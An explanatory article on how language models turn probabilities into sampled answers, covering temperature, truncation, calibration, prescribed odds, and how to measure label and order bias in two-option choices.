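# Do Language Models Turn Uncertainty into Random Choice? Temperature, Calibration and Bias in Sampled Answers

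## What does it mean for a language model to choose at random?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a prompt, it computes the probability of each possible next word, and a random draw from those probabilities determines the next word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini write their replies this way, one word or piece of a word at a time, so two people who ask the same question can get different answers.

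Language models already use chance to generate text, so one might expect the frequency of an answer to match the model's confidence in it. A model with 70% confidence in an answer would give it in about 70 of 100 conversations. Similarly, a model instructed to pick an option with a probability of 70% would pick it about 70 times in 100. Researchers who use models to simulate survey respondents, or to play games where a predictable player loses, depend on models following such instructions.

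Suppose someone asks a model in 100 separate conversations whether Boston or Rome lies farther north, and the model cannot see its earlier answers. It answers Boston, which is correct by about half a degree of latitude, 70 times and Rome 30 times. This count alone does not establish that the model is 70% sure of Boston. If Boston came first in 70 of the prompts and Rome came first in the other 30, a model that always repeats the first name would give the same split with no randomness. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, varies the labels and order of the options to detect such habits.

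When all 100 prompts are identical, that explanation is ruled out. The split shows that the process behind the answers gives Boston a probability near 0.7 (with only 100 answers, the 95% interval runs from about 0.60 to 0.78). It doesn't show whether the model would write "70%" if asked how sure it was, or whether the model is right on 70% of the questions where its answers split like this.

### How a model produces an answer

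The unit that a model adds at each step is a token: a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Every model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them. The model's neural network reads the text so far and computes one score, the logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. A formula named softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

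probability of token i = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K))

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i and K is the size of the vocabulary. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example of a customer-service program with four possible next tokens. The logits are 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking for clarification and −1.0 for denying the request. Their exponentials are 12.182, 3.857, 2.718 and 0.368, which sum to 19.125. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019.

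The last step is the random draw. A pseudo-random number generator, which is ordinary software outside the network, produces a number between 0 and 1. The sampler divides that interval into segments, one for each token and as long as that token's probability, and picks the token whose segment contains the number. In the toy case, looking up the order occupies the segment from 0 to 0.637 and escalating the case occupies the segment from 0.637 to 0.839, so a draw of 0.40 selects the look-up and a draw of 0.70 selects the escalation. The sampler appends the chosen token to the text, and the network computes new logits for the next position.

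With two possible answers, the softmax probabilities depend only on the gap between the two logits. A gap of 0 gives 50/50, a gap of 0.85 gives 70/30, and a gap of 4.6 gives 99/1.

The network computes the probabilities, and the sampler then uses them to draw a token. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, describe this sampling step as external to the model. Simmons (2025), in *Heads or Tails*, treats even the sampler as a fixed function, which returns the same token whenever it receives the same probabilities and the same random number. On this view, all the randomness comes from the random number generator. Some other generative programs, such as generative adversarial networks, start from a random input and transform it by fixed steps, whereas a language model, as *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (2025) explains, introduces randomness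 only when probabilities become output.

For a given prompt, the network does the same arithmetic every time, so it cannot favour Boston in one fresh conversation and Rome in the next. If the answer is a single word, a 70/30 split arises only when the network scores Boston 0.85 higher than Rome in all 100 conversations and the random number generator picks between them. Hydari and Iqbal note that the arithmetic repeats exactly only with the same weights, the same text and the same numerical set-up. A commercial service that processes many requests together may compute slightly different probabilities from one run to the next, but nothing ties those differences to a target such as 70%.

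The sampler does not have to draw at random. Under greedy decoding, it always takes the most likely token. An operator can also set a temperature, a number by which the sampler divides the logits before softmax. Values below 1 concentrate probability on the most likely tokens, and values above 1 spread it more evenly. The formula above uses a temperature of 1.

The odds come from training. A base model is trained only to predict the next token of existing text. If a phrase occurs 1,000 times in that text, followed by "Boston" 700 times and "Rome" 300 times, the training penalty is lowest when the model gives Boston a probability of 0.7. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that came next. It averages 0.61 for a prediction of 0.7 and 0.76 for a prediction of 0.9. Post-training, the later training on instructions, preferences or rewards that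 turns a base model into an assistant, can favor quite different odds. If it gives a reward of 1 for Boston and 0 for Rome, the reward averages 1 for a model that always answers Boston, compared with 0.7 for a model that answers Boston 70% of the time.

### Three probabilities for the same answer

The internal probability of an answer is the probability the network computes for it, which an observer can read from the logits. The stated probability is the one the model writes when asked for it. The sampled frequency is the share of independent conversations in which the answer appears.

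All three can differ for one question. Suppose the network gives Boston a logit of 2.00 and Rome a logit of 1.15, so the internal probability of Boston is 70%. When asked how likely it is that Boston is farther north, the model writes "90%". The operator uses greedy decoding, so the model answers Boston in all 100 conversations.

| Quantity | How an observer obtains it | Value for "Boston" |
|---|---|---|
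| Internal probability | Reads the logits and applies softmax | 70% |
| Stated probability | Asks the model for a figure | 90% |
| Sampled frequency | Counts answers in fresh conversations | 100% |

Every component is working correctly here. With ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1, the frequency would settle near 70%, because the sampler draws from the same probabilities that the observer reads. Anyone who knows the sampler's settings can therefore work out the frequency from the internal probability, or the internal probability from the frequency.

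The stated probability, such as "90%", is itself a string of tokens for which the network computes a separate set of logits, so it has no such link. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) contrasts two accounts of where the figure comes from: it may be a readout of the token probabilities that produced the answer, or it may reflect a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. In the second case, the stated figure could differ from the internal probability and be the better guide to accuracy.

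Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, stress that the internal probability of an answer's tokens depends on the text before them. For example, "Boston" might have a probability of 0.70 after the question alone and 0.85 after a prompt that also asks for a confidence rating. A fair comparison between stated and internal probability has to specify the prompt that preceded the answer and use figures for the same answer.

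Logits are easiest to read when the whole answer fits into one token. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), the two options are labelled 1 and 2, and each option's choice probability is its label's share of the two labels' combined probability. If "1" had a probability of 0.63 and "2" had 0.27, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other tokens, the choice probabilities would be 0.70 and 0.30. Longer answers can begin with the same token, as in Gu and colleagues' example of "move left" and "move right", where the first set of logits gives no information about the direction. A free-form reply can also express one answer in many ways, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues define the probability of an answer as the sum of the probabilities of all the strings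 that express it. There are too many strings to list, so they estimate the sum by sampling many replies at a temperature of 1 and counting how many express that answer.

When a model writes a reasoning trace, the text that works through a problem before the final answer, the random choice happens earlier. Suppose that 70% of traces favour Boston and 30% favour Rome, and that after each trace the network gives the favoured city a probability of 0.99. The overall probability of Boston is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 0.70, but the logits just before the final word will show near-certainty for one city or the other every time. Gu and colleagues warn against relying on those logits because the trace may already have committed the model to an answer. For models that reason at length, and for models whose makers keep the logits private, the practical way to learn the odds is to count answers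 over many conversations.

### A fact to get right, or odds to follow

The question "Boston or Rome" has one right answer, which can be checked on a map, so the probability a model gives to Boston describes the model's uncertainty. The standard for such probabilities is calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy. If a calibrated model gives its favoured answer a probability of 0.7 on each of 200 questions, that answer is right on about 140 of them. Repeating a single question cannot show calibration, because the right answer is the same every time. A model's stated probabilities may be calibrated when its internal ones are not, or the reverse.

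Calibration also doesn't determine how a model should turn its confidence into an answer. Probability matching means choosing each option as often as it is likely to be right. A model with 70% confidence in Boston would answer Boston 70 times out of 100 and Rome 30 times, the same split as in the opening example. Maximising means always choosing the most likely option, so the same model would answer Boston all 100 times. Matching is less accurate than maximising. Sampling at a temperature of 1 produces matching if the model's internal probabilities are calibrated, and greedy decoding maximises. If a model is maximising, a 100/0 split is not a sign of overconfidence.

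A different kind of prompt states the probabilities. In Foster's task, the model must choose between two letters, for example J with probability 70% and F with probability 30%. These are prescribed odds, because the probabilities come from the prompt and the model has no fact to be unsure of. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) point out in *Sample What You Say* that such a task has no correct answer to check, because every outcome with a positive target probability is a valid draw. Only the frequencies can be wrong. A perfect sampler would reply J ten times in a row about one time in 35, but a hundred in a row would practically rule out a perfect sampler.

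Giving the same answer 100 times is therefore sensible for a model that is 70% sure about Boston, but a model told to choose J 70% of the time fails to follow the instruction if it does this. To follow prescribed odds with a one-token answer, the network must also convert the numbers in the prompt into a matching gap between two logits, which takes more than understanding the instruction. Foster's prompts range from 1% to 99%, which at a temperature of 1 requires gaps from about −4.6 to 4.6.

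Some requests fit neither description. "Guess 0 or 1" has no right answer unless someone has hidden a number, and it doesn't specify any odds. Anyone who calls the replies biased has to choose a standard to compare them with, usually 50/50. "Pick 0 or 1 at random" comes closer to specifying even odds, though it doesn't state them.

Calibration cannot measure success at prescribed odds, since it compares confidence with correctness. Renda, Hopkins and Carbin (2023), in *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?*, made a similar point when they judged calibration insufficient for assessing the distribution that a model's samples form. They measured error by total variation distance, or TV, as do Arabi and colleagues. For a target distribution q and an actual distribution p over the same options,

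TV(p, q) = ½ × (sum over all options of |p − q|)

Total variation distance (TV) is half the sum of the absolute differences between the prescribed and actual shares. It is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap. If the prompt prescribes 70/30 and the model produces 90/10, the two differences are 0.2 each and the TV is 0.2. If four options should each get 25% but actually get 10%, 20%, 60% and 10%, the differences add up to 0.70 and the TV is 0.35, so about a third of the draws would have to move to another option to match the target. Small samples inflate TV a little. Even a perfect 70/30 sampler has an average TV of about 0.04 in samples of 100 draws.

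TV also helps show whether an error comes from the network's probabilities or from the way answers are chosen. Simmons imagines a model that should imitate a fair coin and whose network gives heads a probability of 0.51 and tails 0.49. These probabilities are only 0.01 from the target, but greedy decoding produces heads every time, so the TV of the answers is 0.5. In another of his examples, the network gives heads 0.9 and tails 0.1. Even if the sampler draws faithfully from these probabilities, the answers will miss the target by 0.4 because the probabilities themselves are wrong.

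## What does temperature do to a choice between two options?

Temperature is the usual setting for controlling how varied a model's replies are, so an operator whose model repeats one answer too often may try raising it. For a choice between two one-token answers, a formula gives the exact effect of dividing the logits by a temperature T.

### The rule for two options

Let z₁ be the logit of the favoured option, z₂ the logit of the other, and d the gap z₁ − z₂. After division by T, softmax gives the favoured option a probability of

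p = exp(z₁/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(z₁/T) leaves only the gap:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T))

The odds, meaning the favoured option's probability divided by the other's, are exp(d/T). At T = 1 they are exp(d), and any other temperature raises that value to the power 1/T. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds, and a temperature of 2 takes their square root.

Suppose the network gives Boston 70% and Rome 30% at T = 1. The odds are 2.33 and the logit gap is 0.847. At T = 0.5 the odds become 5.44, so Boston's probability rises to 84.5%. At T = 2 the odds become 1.53 and Boston's probability falls to 60.4%. The network computes the same logits in all three cases. An observer can recover the internal probability from a count of answers by raising the observed odds to the power T and converting the result to a probability.

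| Favoured option at T = 1 | At T = 0.5 | At T = 2 | At T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 84.5% | 60.4% | 52.1% |
| 90% | 98.8% | 75.0% | 55.5% |
| 99% | 99.99% | 90.9% | 61.3% |

As T approaches 0, d/T grows without bound and the favoured option's probability approaches 100%. As T grows, d/T shrinks towards 0 and every choice approaches 50/50. For any positive T, d/T has the same sign as d, so changing the temperature never changes which option is more likely. If a prompt asks for the letter J 30% of the time and the network gives it 70%, even a very high temperature lowers J only to about 50%, still 20 points too high.

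A single temperature also can't correct different errors on different prompts. If the prescribed odds have a natural logarithm of L, the temperature that produces them from a gap of d is d/L. When the prescribed split is 70/30 and the network gives 90/10, the right temperature is 2.197/0.847, or about 2.6. When the prescribed split is 90/10 and the network gives 70/30, it is about 0.39. Setting T to 2.6 for both prompts would correct the first but reduce the favoured option in the second to 58%, instead of the prescribed 90%. If a model is overconfident on most factual questions, one raised temperature can still improve its calibration on average, because most of the errors are in the same direction.

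### Why a gap of 14 nats is out of reach

Researchers often give logit gaps in nats. A nat is a unit for differences between natural logarithms, and each additional nat multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.72. A gap of 0.847 nats gives odds of 70/30, and a gap of 14 nats gives odds of about 1.2 million to 1.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found gaps of this size in OpenAI's GPT-4o when their prompts prescribed odds. Shrinking a gap of 14 nats to 0.847 takes a temperature of 14/0.847, or about 16.5. Jang and colleagues put the figure near 17 and note that the model's programming interface (API) allows at most 2. At T = 2 the gap is still 7 nats, or odds of about 1,100 to 1.

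Their measurements also show how much the required temperature varies between prompts for one model:

- A prompt prescribing 70/30 produced a gap of 14.75 nats, which calls for T = 17.4.
- A prompt prescribing 50/30/20 produced a gap of 3.75 nats between the top two options. Bringing those two into the ratio 50:30 calls for T = 7.3.
- A prompt prescribing five options at 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5% produced a gap of over 16 nats and calls for a temperature of about 56 or more.
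- A prompt prescribing an even split between 1 and 5 produced a gap of 9.21 nats, which no finite temperature can reduce to zero.

Even if the API allowed T = 17, almost all replies would be useless, because a higher temperature also raises the probabilities of the other tokens in the vocabulary. Suppose there are 100,000 of them, each 30 nats below the favoured option. Their combined probability is about one in 100 million at T = 1 and about 3% at T = 2. At T = 17 it exceeds 99.99%, so fewer than one reply in 10,000 would contain either option. Those few valid replies would still split close to 70/30, because the other tokens don't affect the odds between the two options.

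### Top-p and top-k

Samplers have two other common settings, which remove tokens from the draw. Top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The sampler then rescales the remaining probabilities so they add up to 1.

Neither setting changes the odds between two options if both remain, but either can remove the less likely one. With top-p at 0.95, a 90/10 choice stays 90/10, but a 97/3 choice becomes 100/0 because the more likely option reaches the threshold by itself.

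Temperature and top-p can also combine to remove an option. Gu and colleagues ran Alibaba's Qwen3 models at the recommended settings of T = 0.6, top-p = 0.95 and top-k = 20. If a model assigns two answers probabilities of 90% and 10%, a temperature of 0.6 raises the favoured answer to 97.5%. If the sampler then applies top-p, it discards the other answer because the favoured one already exceeds the 95% threshold, so the model never gives an answer to which it had assigned a 10% probability.

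Truncation can be useful at high temperatures because it blocks stray tokens. An operator who controls the sampler could turn a gap of 14.75 nats into a 70/30 split by setting top-k to 2 and T to 17.4, provided the two options are the two most likely tokens. However, the operator would have to measure the gap and calculate a new temperature for every prompt.

### Tests on immediate answers

Foster's tests come closest to the formula's conditions. Foster used three open-weight models, which can be downloaded and run locally, and so could control the sampler. The models answered with a single letter and no reasoning trace, and top-p and top-k truncation were turned off. Foster planned to test seven temperatures from 0.25 to 2 on prompts that prescribed odds. If fewer than 95% of a model's initial block of replies at a temperature were valid, Foster dropped that temperature and all higher ones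 for that model.

Only Google's Gemma 4 reached T = 2, where 80% of its replies were valid. Qwen3.8 passed at T = 1.25, but its share of valid replies fell to 85.5% at 1.5. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning passed at 1 and fell to 82.9% at 1.25. Most of the invalid replies had the wrong format or ran to the 256-token limit, as one would expect when higher temperatures make unlikely tokens more probable.

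The table compares each model's results at its lowest temperature and its highest valid one. The error is the average gap, in percentage points, between the prescribed probability and the actual share of replies, over nine prescribed probabilities. For two options, this equals the average TV times 100. With this number of replies, even a perfect sampler would show an error of about 1.3 points. Across the eight unequal splits, it would choose the less likely letter 17.3% of the time.

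| Model | Temperatures | Error, lowest to highest T | Less likely letter, lowest to highest T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 | 0.25 to 1.25 | 17.6 to 9.5 | 1.6% to 19.8% |
| Gemma 4 | 0.25 to 1.5 | 18.2 to 18.0 | 0% to 0% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 0.25 to 1 | 36.7 to 29.8 | 36.6% to 37.8% |

Raising the temperature helped Qwen3.8 most, but its error reached a minimum of 9.1 points at T = 1 and rose slightly at 1.25, because some of its choices needed a lower temperature and others a higher one. At T = 1, it chose a letter with a prescribed probability of 1% in about 18% of replies. Applying the formula to that overall share, a temperature of about 0.33 would bring it down to 1%. Qwen3.8 also chose a letter with a prescribed probability of 67% in about 89% of replies, and correcting that would take a temperature of about 2.95. These estimates are rough, since each share pools 12 versions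 of the prompt with different letters and listing orders, but they are too far apart for any single temperature to come close to correcting both errors.

Gemma 4 never chose the less likely letter in 23,040 replies to prompts with unequal odds. Because 3,840 of those replies were at T = 1.5, the letter's true rate at that temperature was probably below 0.08%, which implies a typical gap of more than 10 nats. This gap is of the same order of magnitude as those in GPT-4o, and it explains why raising T from 0.25 to 1.5 made almost no difference.

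By contrast, Nemotron favoured the letter whose probability the instruction gave first. It still chose that letter in 56% of replies when the instruction set its probability at 1%. Raising the temperature reduced the error by moving the choices towards 50/50, but could not make the model favour the other letter.

Foster also varied temperature in a two-player game in which one player wins if their actions match and the other wins if they differ. In one version, the player trying to avoid a match should choose "Left" 12.5% of the time to be unexploitable. Raising the temperature made Gemma 4's choices less repetitive but moved the average further from this target. It chose "Left" 28.1% of the time at T = 0.25 and 31.7% at T = 1.5. It gave the same action at least 95% of the time on 201 of 216 prompts at the lowest temperature and on 152 at the highest.

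Jang and colleagues tested smaller changes on survey questions. They had GPT-4o answer 13 questions from the perspective of 100 fictional people and compared the answers with those of real respondents. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.5 reduced the average TV from 0.490 to 0.463. When top-p varied between 0.5 and 1, the average stayed between 0.482 and 0.493, with no clear trend. In repeated calls at T = 1.5, answers from the same fictional person became slightly more varied, so temperature did have an effect, but it was far too small to reproduce the spread of human answers.

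### Answers that follow a reasoning trace

The two-option formula assumes that the answer is the next token after the prompt. If a model writes a reasoning trace first, the probability of the answer is an average over all the traces it could write:

P(answer) = sum over traces of P(trace) × P(answer given that trace)

*From Model Choice to Model Belief* (Sun and Zhang, 2025) analyses this average for any reply with text before the choice. In its example, a model chooses between two brands of diapers, Pampers and Huggies. One reply might name Pampers within a few words, while another might first comment on the information provided and then name Huggies, so the probabilities just before the brand name differ from run to run.

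Sun and Zhang use the term "model belief" for the options' probabilities at that point, rescaled to add up to 1. They prove that the average model belief over many runs equals how often the model chooses each option. Each run's choice is a random draw from that run's probabilities, so averaging the probabilities gives the same result as averaging the choices. The proof requires a temperature of 1 and sampling from the full vocabulary. At other settings, the sampler draws from altered probabilities, so the original ones no longer match the choices.

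In the earlier Boston example, where the traces split 70/30 and each makes its city 99% likely, the variance of the choice is 0.212. Differences between traces account for 0.202 of this and sampling the final token for 0.010, so about 95% of the variance arises before that token is sampled.

If the sampler applied a temperature of 2 to only the final token, the 99% would become 90.9% and Boston's overall share would fall from 69.6% to 66.3%. Applying the two-option formula to the overall share would wrongly give 60.2%. In practice, the sampler uses the same temperature for every token, including those in the trace, so the result can be even more unexpected.

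Suppose a trace can begin with one of three words, and that word determines the answer. One word has a probability of 40% and leads to Rome. The other two have 30% each and lead to Boston. At T = 1 the model answers Boston 60% of the time. At T = 0.25 the probability of the Rome word rises to 61%, so the model answers Rome most of the time. At T = 2 Boston's share rises to 63%, further from an even split. When several traces lead to the same answer, lowering the temperature can therefore reverse a preference, and raising it can strengthen one. Neither can happen with a one-token answer.

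Sun and Zhang also show that averaging probabilities gives a less noisy estimate of the odds than counting choices. In their study of simulated shoppers facing different prices, averaging needed only about a twentieth of the computation. The advantage depends on how open the choice still is when the model reaches the answer. In the Boston example, the traces have almost settled the choice by then, so averaging would save only about 5% of the runs.

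Two sets of experiments varied the temperature of models that reason before they answer. *Failure to Mix* (Yang and Zhang, 2025) prompted Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer 1 with a given probability and 0 otherwise. When that probability was 45%, the model answered 1 in only 2 of 100 calls. Over the whole range of probabilities, its answers switched abruptly from 0 to 1 at about 50%.

Yang and Zhang suspected that the default temperature was too low, so they raised it to 2, the maximum the API allowed. They report "essentially no effect". If the default was 1 and the answer had been a single token, the formula would predict an increase from 2% to 12.5% at that 45% setting. The step may have persisted because the model's traces nearly always reach the same conclusion, but the experiment does not show that the traces are the cause.

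Gu and colleagues tested a wider range of sampler settings, changing one at a time. They asked Qwen3 models for random digits from 0 to 9 and for numbers from a bell curve. The temperature ranged from 0 to 2, top-p from 0.1 to 1, and top-k from 10 to 10,000, plus a test with no top-k limit. Statistical tests rejected a match with the target distribution in every case. The best result, for the bell curve at T = 1.8, had a p-value of about 0.00000007, which means a perfect sampler would almost never produce a sample that far from the target.

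A small p-value does not show how large the error is, and Gu and colleagues note that the samples got closer to the targets at high temperatures. They therefore also tested temperatures between 2.5 and 10. The samples still failed the tests, and the replies started to break down. The models often failed to put the number in the requested box and produced more extreme numbers.

These experiments cover models from 2025. Foster ran the newer commercial models with reasoning at only one temperature each, so their results don't show what changing it would do. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash ran at T = 1. Claude Haiku 5.5 ran at Anthropic's default, which Foster used when an API accepted no temperature setting. Foster also notes that the providers do not disclose all their sampler settings. Without those settings, outsiders cannot convert a sampled frequency into an internal probability,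 even for a one-token answer.

### Why answers can vary at a temperature of 0

The two-option formula does not work at T = 0 because it would require dividing by zero. Software uses greedy decoding at this setting instead, so the same prompt should always produce the same reply. Foster therefore collected one reply per prompt version at T = 0 and used these runs only to compare labels and listing orders.

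However, the numerical set-up, one of Hydari and Iqbal's conditions for identical results, can vary from run to run. Computers round the result of each operation to a limited precision, so the order of operations can affect the total. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A service that groups requests from many users may add the same numbers in a different order when the group size changes.

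Rounding differences can be larger in the compact number formats many models use. Foster ran Gemma 4 in bf16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If two options are nearly tied and rounding changes the gap from +0.125 to −0.125, the first option's probability at T = 1 falls from 53% to 47%, which is hard to notice without thousands of replies. At T = 0, the same change makes the model switch from always choosing the first option to always choosing the second. Rounding therefore matters most at T = 0, the setting people choose to avoid variation, but only when the top two tokens are close. With a gap of 14 nats, there is no realistic chance that rounding would change the answer.

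A long reasoning trace contains many more places where a near-tie can occur. If rounding changes one early token, the model generates every later token from a different text and may reach a different answer. An operator who repeats the same prompt at T = 0 can therefore get both answers, even though nothing was drawn at random.

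## How is a bias between two answers, such as 0 and 1, measured?

Suppose someone asks a model to guess 0 or 1 in 100 separate conversations, and 75 of the replies are 1. The model may be biased toward the digit 1, or it may tend to repeat whichever digit the prompt mentions last. The wording of the request may also affect its answers, and chance alone can move the count by several replies. To separate these causes, a researcher has to vary the prompt systematically and collect enough replies to each version to limit the effect of chance.

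Since the request prescribes no odds, a departure from 50/50 shows a preference for one answer but not a failure to follow an instruction.

### A protocol for "guess 0 or 1"

1. Start a fresh conversation for every reply. Models that can see their earlier guesses often balance them, so guesses from one conversation are not independent.
2. Switch off memory and tools. A chatbot with a code tool can draw from a random number generator, which would hide the model's own bias.
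3. Keep the model version, the operator's standing instructions, the reasoning mode and the sampler settings fixed. A temperature of 1 without top-p or top-k truncation leaves the network's probabilities unchanged.
4. Use both listing orders, "0 or 1" and "1 or 0", equally often.
5. Repeat the test with other label pairs, such as A and B, and with paraphrases, such as "Pick 0 or 1".
6. Decide in advance how many replies to collect and which ones count as valid.
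7. Apply an exact binomial test to each version of the prompt before combining the versions.

Foster used 12 versions of each prompt, combining three letter pairs (J and F, K and Q, W and Z), two ways of assigning the letters to the two actions, and two listing orders. The assignment matters when the actions have different payoffs or odds. In "guess 0 or 1", the digits are themselves the answers, so each pair needs only two versions, one for each listing order.

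Paraphrases should change the words, since changes in spacing or punctuation have little effect. In survey tests on GPT-4o, Jang and colleagues used entropy to measure how much a fictional person's answers varied. Entropy is 0 when the answer never changes and 1.61 nats when five answers are equally common. Randomising the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the personal description raised the entropy by 0.417 nats, compared with 0.003 nats for randomising spaces, punctuation and the opening phrase.

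Some replies contain neither answer. Foster sorts these into replies in the wrong format, replies that name a letter the prompt did not offer, refusals, and replies that reach the length limit. Foster then draws replacements until every version has its quota of valid replies. Arabi and colleagues exclude unreadable replies from the evaluation and report their rate separately.

Both rules measure the share among valid replies, which can mislead if many replies are invalid. Suppose 100 replies contain 48 ones, 32 zeros and 20 refusals. The share of ones among valid replies is 60%, but if the model had answered every time, the share could have been anywhere from 48% to 68%. That range includes 50%, so the data are compatible with no preference for 1.

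In an early study, *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024) asked several models to flip a coin. Google's Gemma refused, replying that it could not generate random numbers. They added the word "simulate" to Gemma's prompt, which produced usable replies but made its prompt different from the one given to the other models.

Van Koevering and Kleinberg's results for GPT-4 show why the treatment of refusals matters. Heads made up 65% of its responses at T = 0 and 93% at T = 0.5, although a lower temperature should strengthen a preference when the answer is a single token. They note that the output of commercial services can vary even at T = 0, and report that the ChatGPT models refused more often than others. If refusals counted as responses, they would lower the share of heads even if the model never answered tails.

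The exact binomial test calculates how likely a perfect 50/50 sampler is to produce a count at least as uneven as the observed one. Such a sampler gives exactly k ones in n replies with probability C(n, k)/2ⁿ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k replies out of n. The p-value is the sum of these probabilities over every count at least as far from n/2 as the observed count. For 60 ones in 100 replies it is 0.057, and for 61 it is 0.035, so at the usual threshold of 0.05 a researcher needs at least 61 replies of one kind out of 100 to report a bias.

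Testing many pairs produces false alarms. Eleven word pairs and five models give 55 comparisons, and at a significance threshold of 0.05, perfect samplers would produce two or three significant results by chance. Lowering the threshold to 0.05/55, or about 0.0009, keeps the probability of even one false alarm below 5%. Collecting replies until the result becomes significant also raises the false-alarm rate, so the protocol fixes the number of replies in advance.

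### Separating label bias from order bias

Suppose a model answers 1 in 90% of its replies to "Guess 1 or 0" and in 60% of its replies to "Guess 0 or 1". The label bias is the difference between the average of these shares, 75%, and 50%, so the model favours the digit 1 by 25 percentage points. The order bias is half the difference between the two shares, so the model favours the first option by 15 points. The share of 1s equals 50 + 25 + 15 = 90% when 1 is listed first and 50 + 25 − 15 = 60% when it is listed second.

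Percentage points work poorly near 0% and 100% because biases can add up to an impossible share. A label bias of 40 points with the same order bias, for example, would imply a share of 105%. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, avoid this because they have no upper or lower limit. For a one-token answer at T = 1, they equal the gap between the two logits.

The log-odds of 90% are ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, and those of 60% are ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. Half their sum gives a label bias of 1.30, and half their difference gives an order bias of 0.90. Raising the temperature to 2 halves every logit gap, so it halves both biases:

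| | Share at T = 1 | Log-odds at T = 1 | Log-odds at T = 2 | Share at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1" comes first | 90% | 2.20 | 1.10 | 75% |
| "1" comes second | 60% | 0.41 | 0.20 | 55% |
| Label bias | 25 points | 1.30 | 0.65 | 15 points |
| Order bias | 15 points | 0.90 | 0.45 | 10 points |

The two biases change by different proportions when measured in points. The difference is larger at T = 0.5, where the shares would be 98.8% and 69.2%. The label bias would grow to 34 points, but the order bias would stay at about 15 because the higher share is already close to 100%. Both biases would double in log-odds. Log-odds are therefore better for comparing temperatures, while points show directly how many replies a bias affects. If the model reasons before answering, the researcher has to repeat the test at each temperature.

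The log-odds estimate is infinite if all 100 replies are 1. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to both counts, which gives ln(100.5/0.5), or about 5.3. This figure depends on the correction and the number of replies, so it shows only that the preference is strong.

### How many replies are enough?

For a share p measured from n independent replies, the 95% margin of error is approximately

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

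Near 50%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points with 100 replies, 5 with 400 and 1 with 10,000. Halving it requires four times as many replies. Foster collected 480 replies per decision from each open-weight model and, to limit costs, only 120 from each commercial model, which gives margins of about 4.5 and 9 points.

In the invented example, 100 replies for each listing order would give both biases a margin of error of about 5.6 points, and both would be clearly different from zero. The replies to "Guess 0 or 1" alone would not establish a preference for 1, because 60 ones in 100 is just short of statistical significance.

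The margin of error covers only the random variation in replies to the prompts tested. In Foster's matching game, Qwen3.8 chose J over F in 35.5% of its immediate answers and K over Q in 64.7%. Both shares are precise because each comes from nearly 3,000 replies, but a researcher who tested only one pair would reach a different conclusion about the model depending on the pair. Ten thousand replies to one prompt measure the bias on that prompt to within a percentage point, but give no information about other prompts. Once each version of the prompt has a few hundred replies, adding new versions is usually more informative than collecting more replies to the old ones.

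Sampling error also inflates TV, and the average TV that a perfect sampler would show is the noise floor. It falls as the number of replies grows and rises with the number of options:

| Replies | 95% margin near 50% | Noise floor, fair coin | Noise floor, 100 equally likely numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.8 points | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| 400 | 4.9 points | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 point | 0.004 | 0.04 |

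A TV of 0.37 from 100 replies would therefore be strong evidence of bias for a coin flip but normal for numbers from 1 to 100. Arabi and colleagues make such results comparable by reporting excess TV, the measured TV minus the noise floor for the same target and number of replies. They estimate the floor by simulating a perfect sampler. If a model gives 60 ones in 100 replies, its measured TV is 0.10 and its excess TV is 0.06. A perfect sampler averages an excess TV of 0, though a single sample can give a negative value by chance.

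Excess TV slightly understates a large bias. If a model's true share of ones is 75%, its true TV from a fair coin is 0.25. The measured TV also averages about 0.25, because samples above and below 75% cancel out. Subtracting the floor lowers this by 0.04, to 0.21, with 100 replies, but by only 0.004 with 10,000. Foster avoids the problem by reporting the measured error and the perfect sampler's error separately.

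### How a pooled share can hide a bias

Combining replies from several versions of a prompt can make a predictable model look random. The clearest case is Foster's matching game, in which a player called Row wants the two players' actions to match. A number k sets Row's prize for one of the two possible matches. At k = 2, Row's prize is the same for both matches, so neither action has an advantage and the unexploitable strategy is to choose each action half the time.

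Gemma 4, reasoning before each answer, played Row in 1,440 games at k = 2 and chose the first-listed action every time, so anyone who saw the prompt could have predicted its answer. But each action was listed first in half the prompts, so the model chose each one exactly 720 times. The pooled share is 50%, its TV from a fair coin is 0, and the exact binomial test gives a p-value of 1. A perfect sampler would produce such an even split only about 2% of the time.

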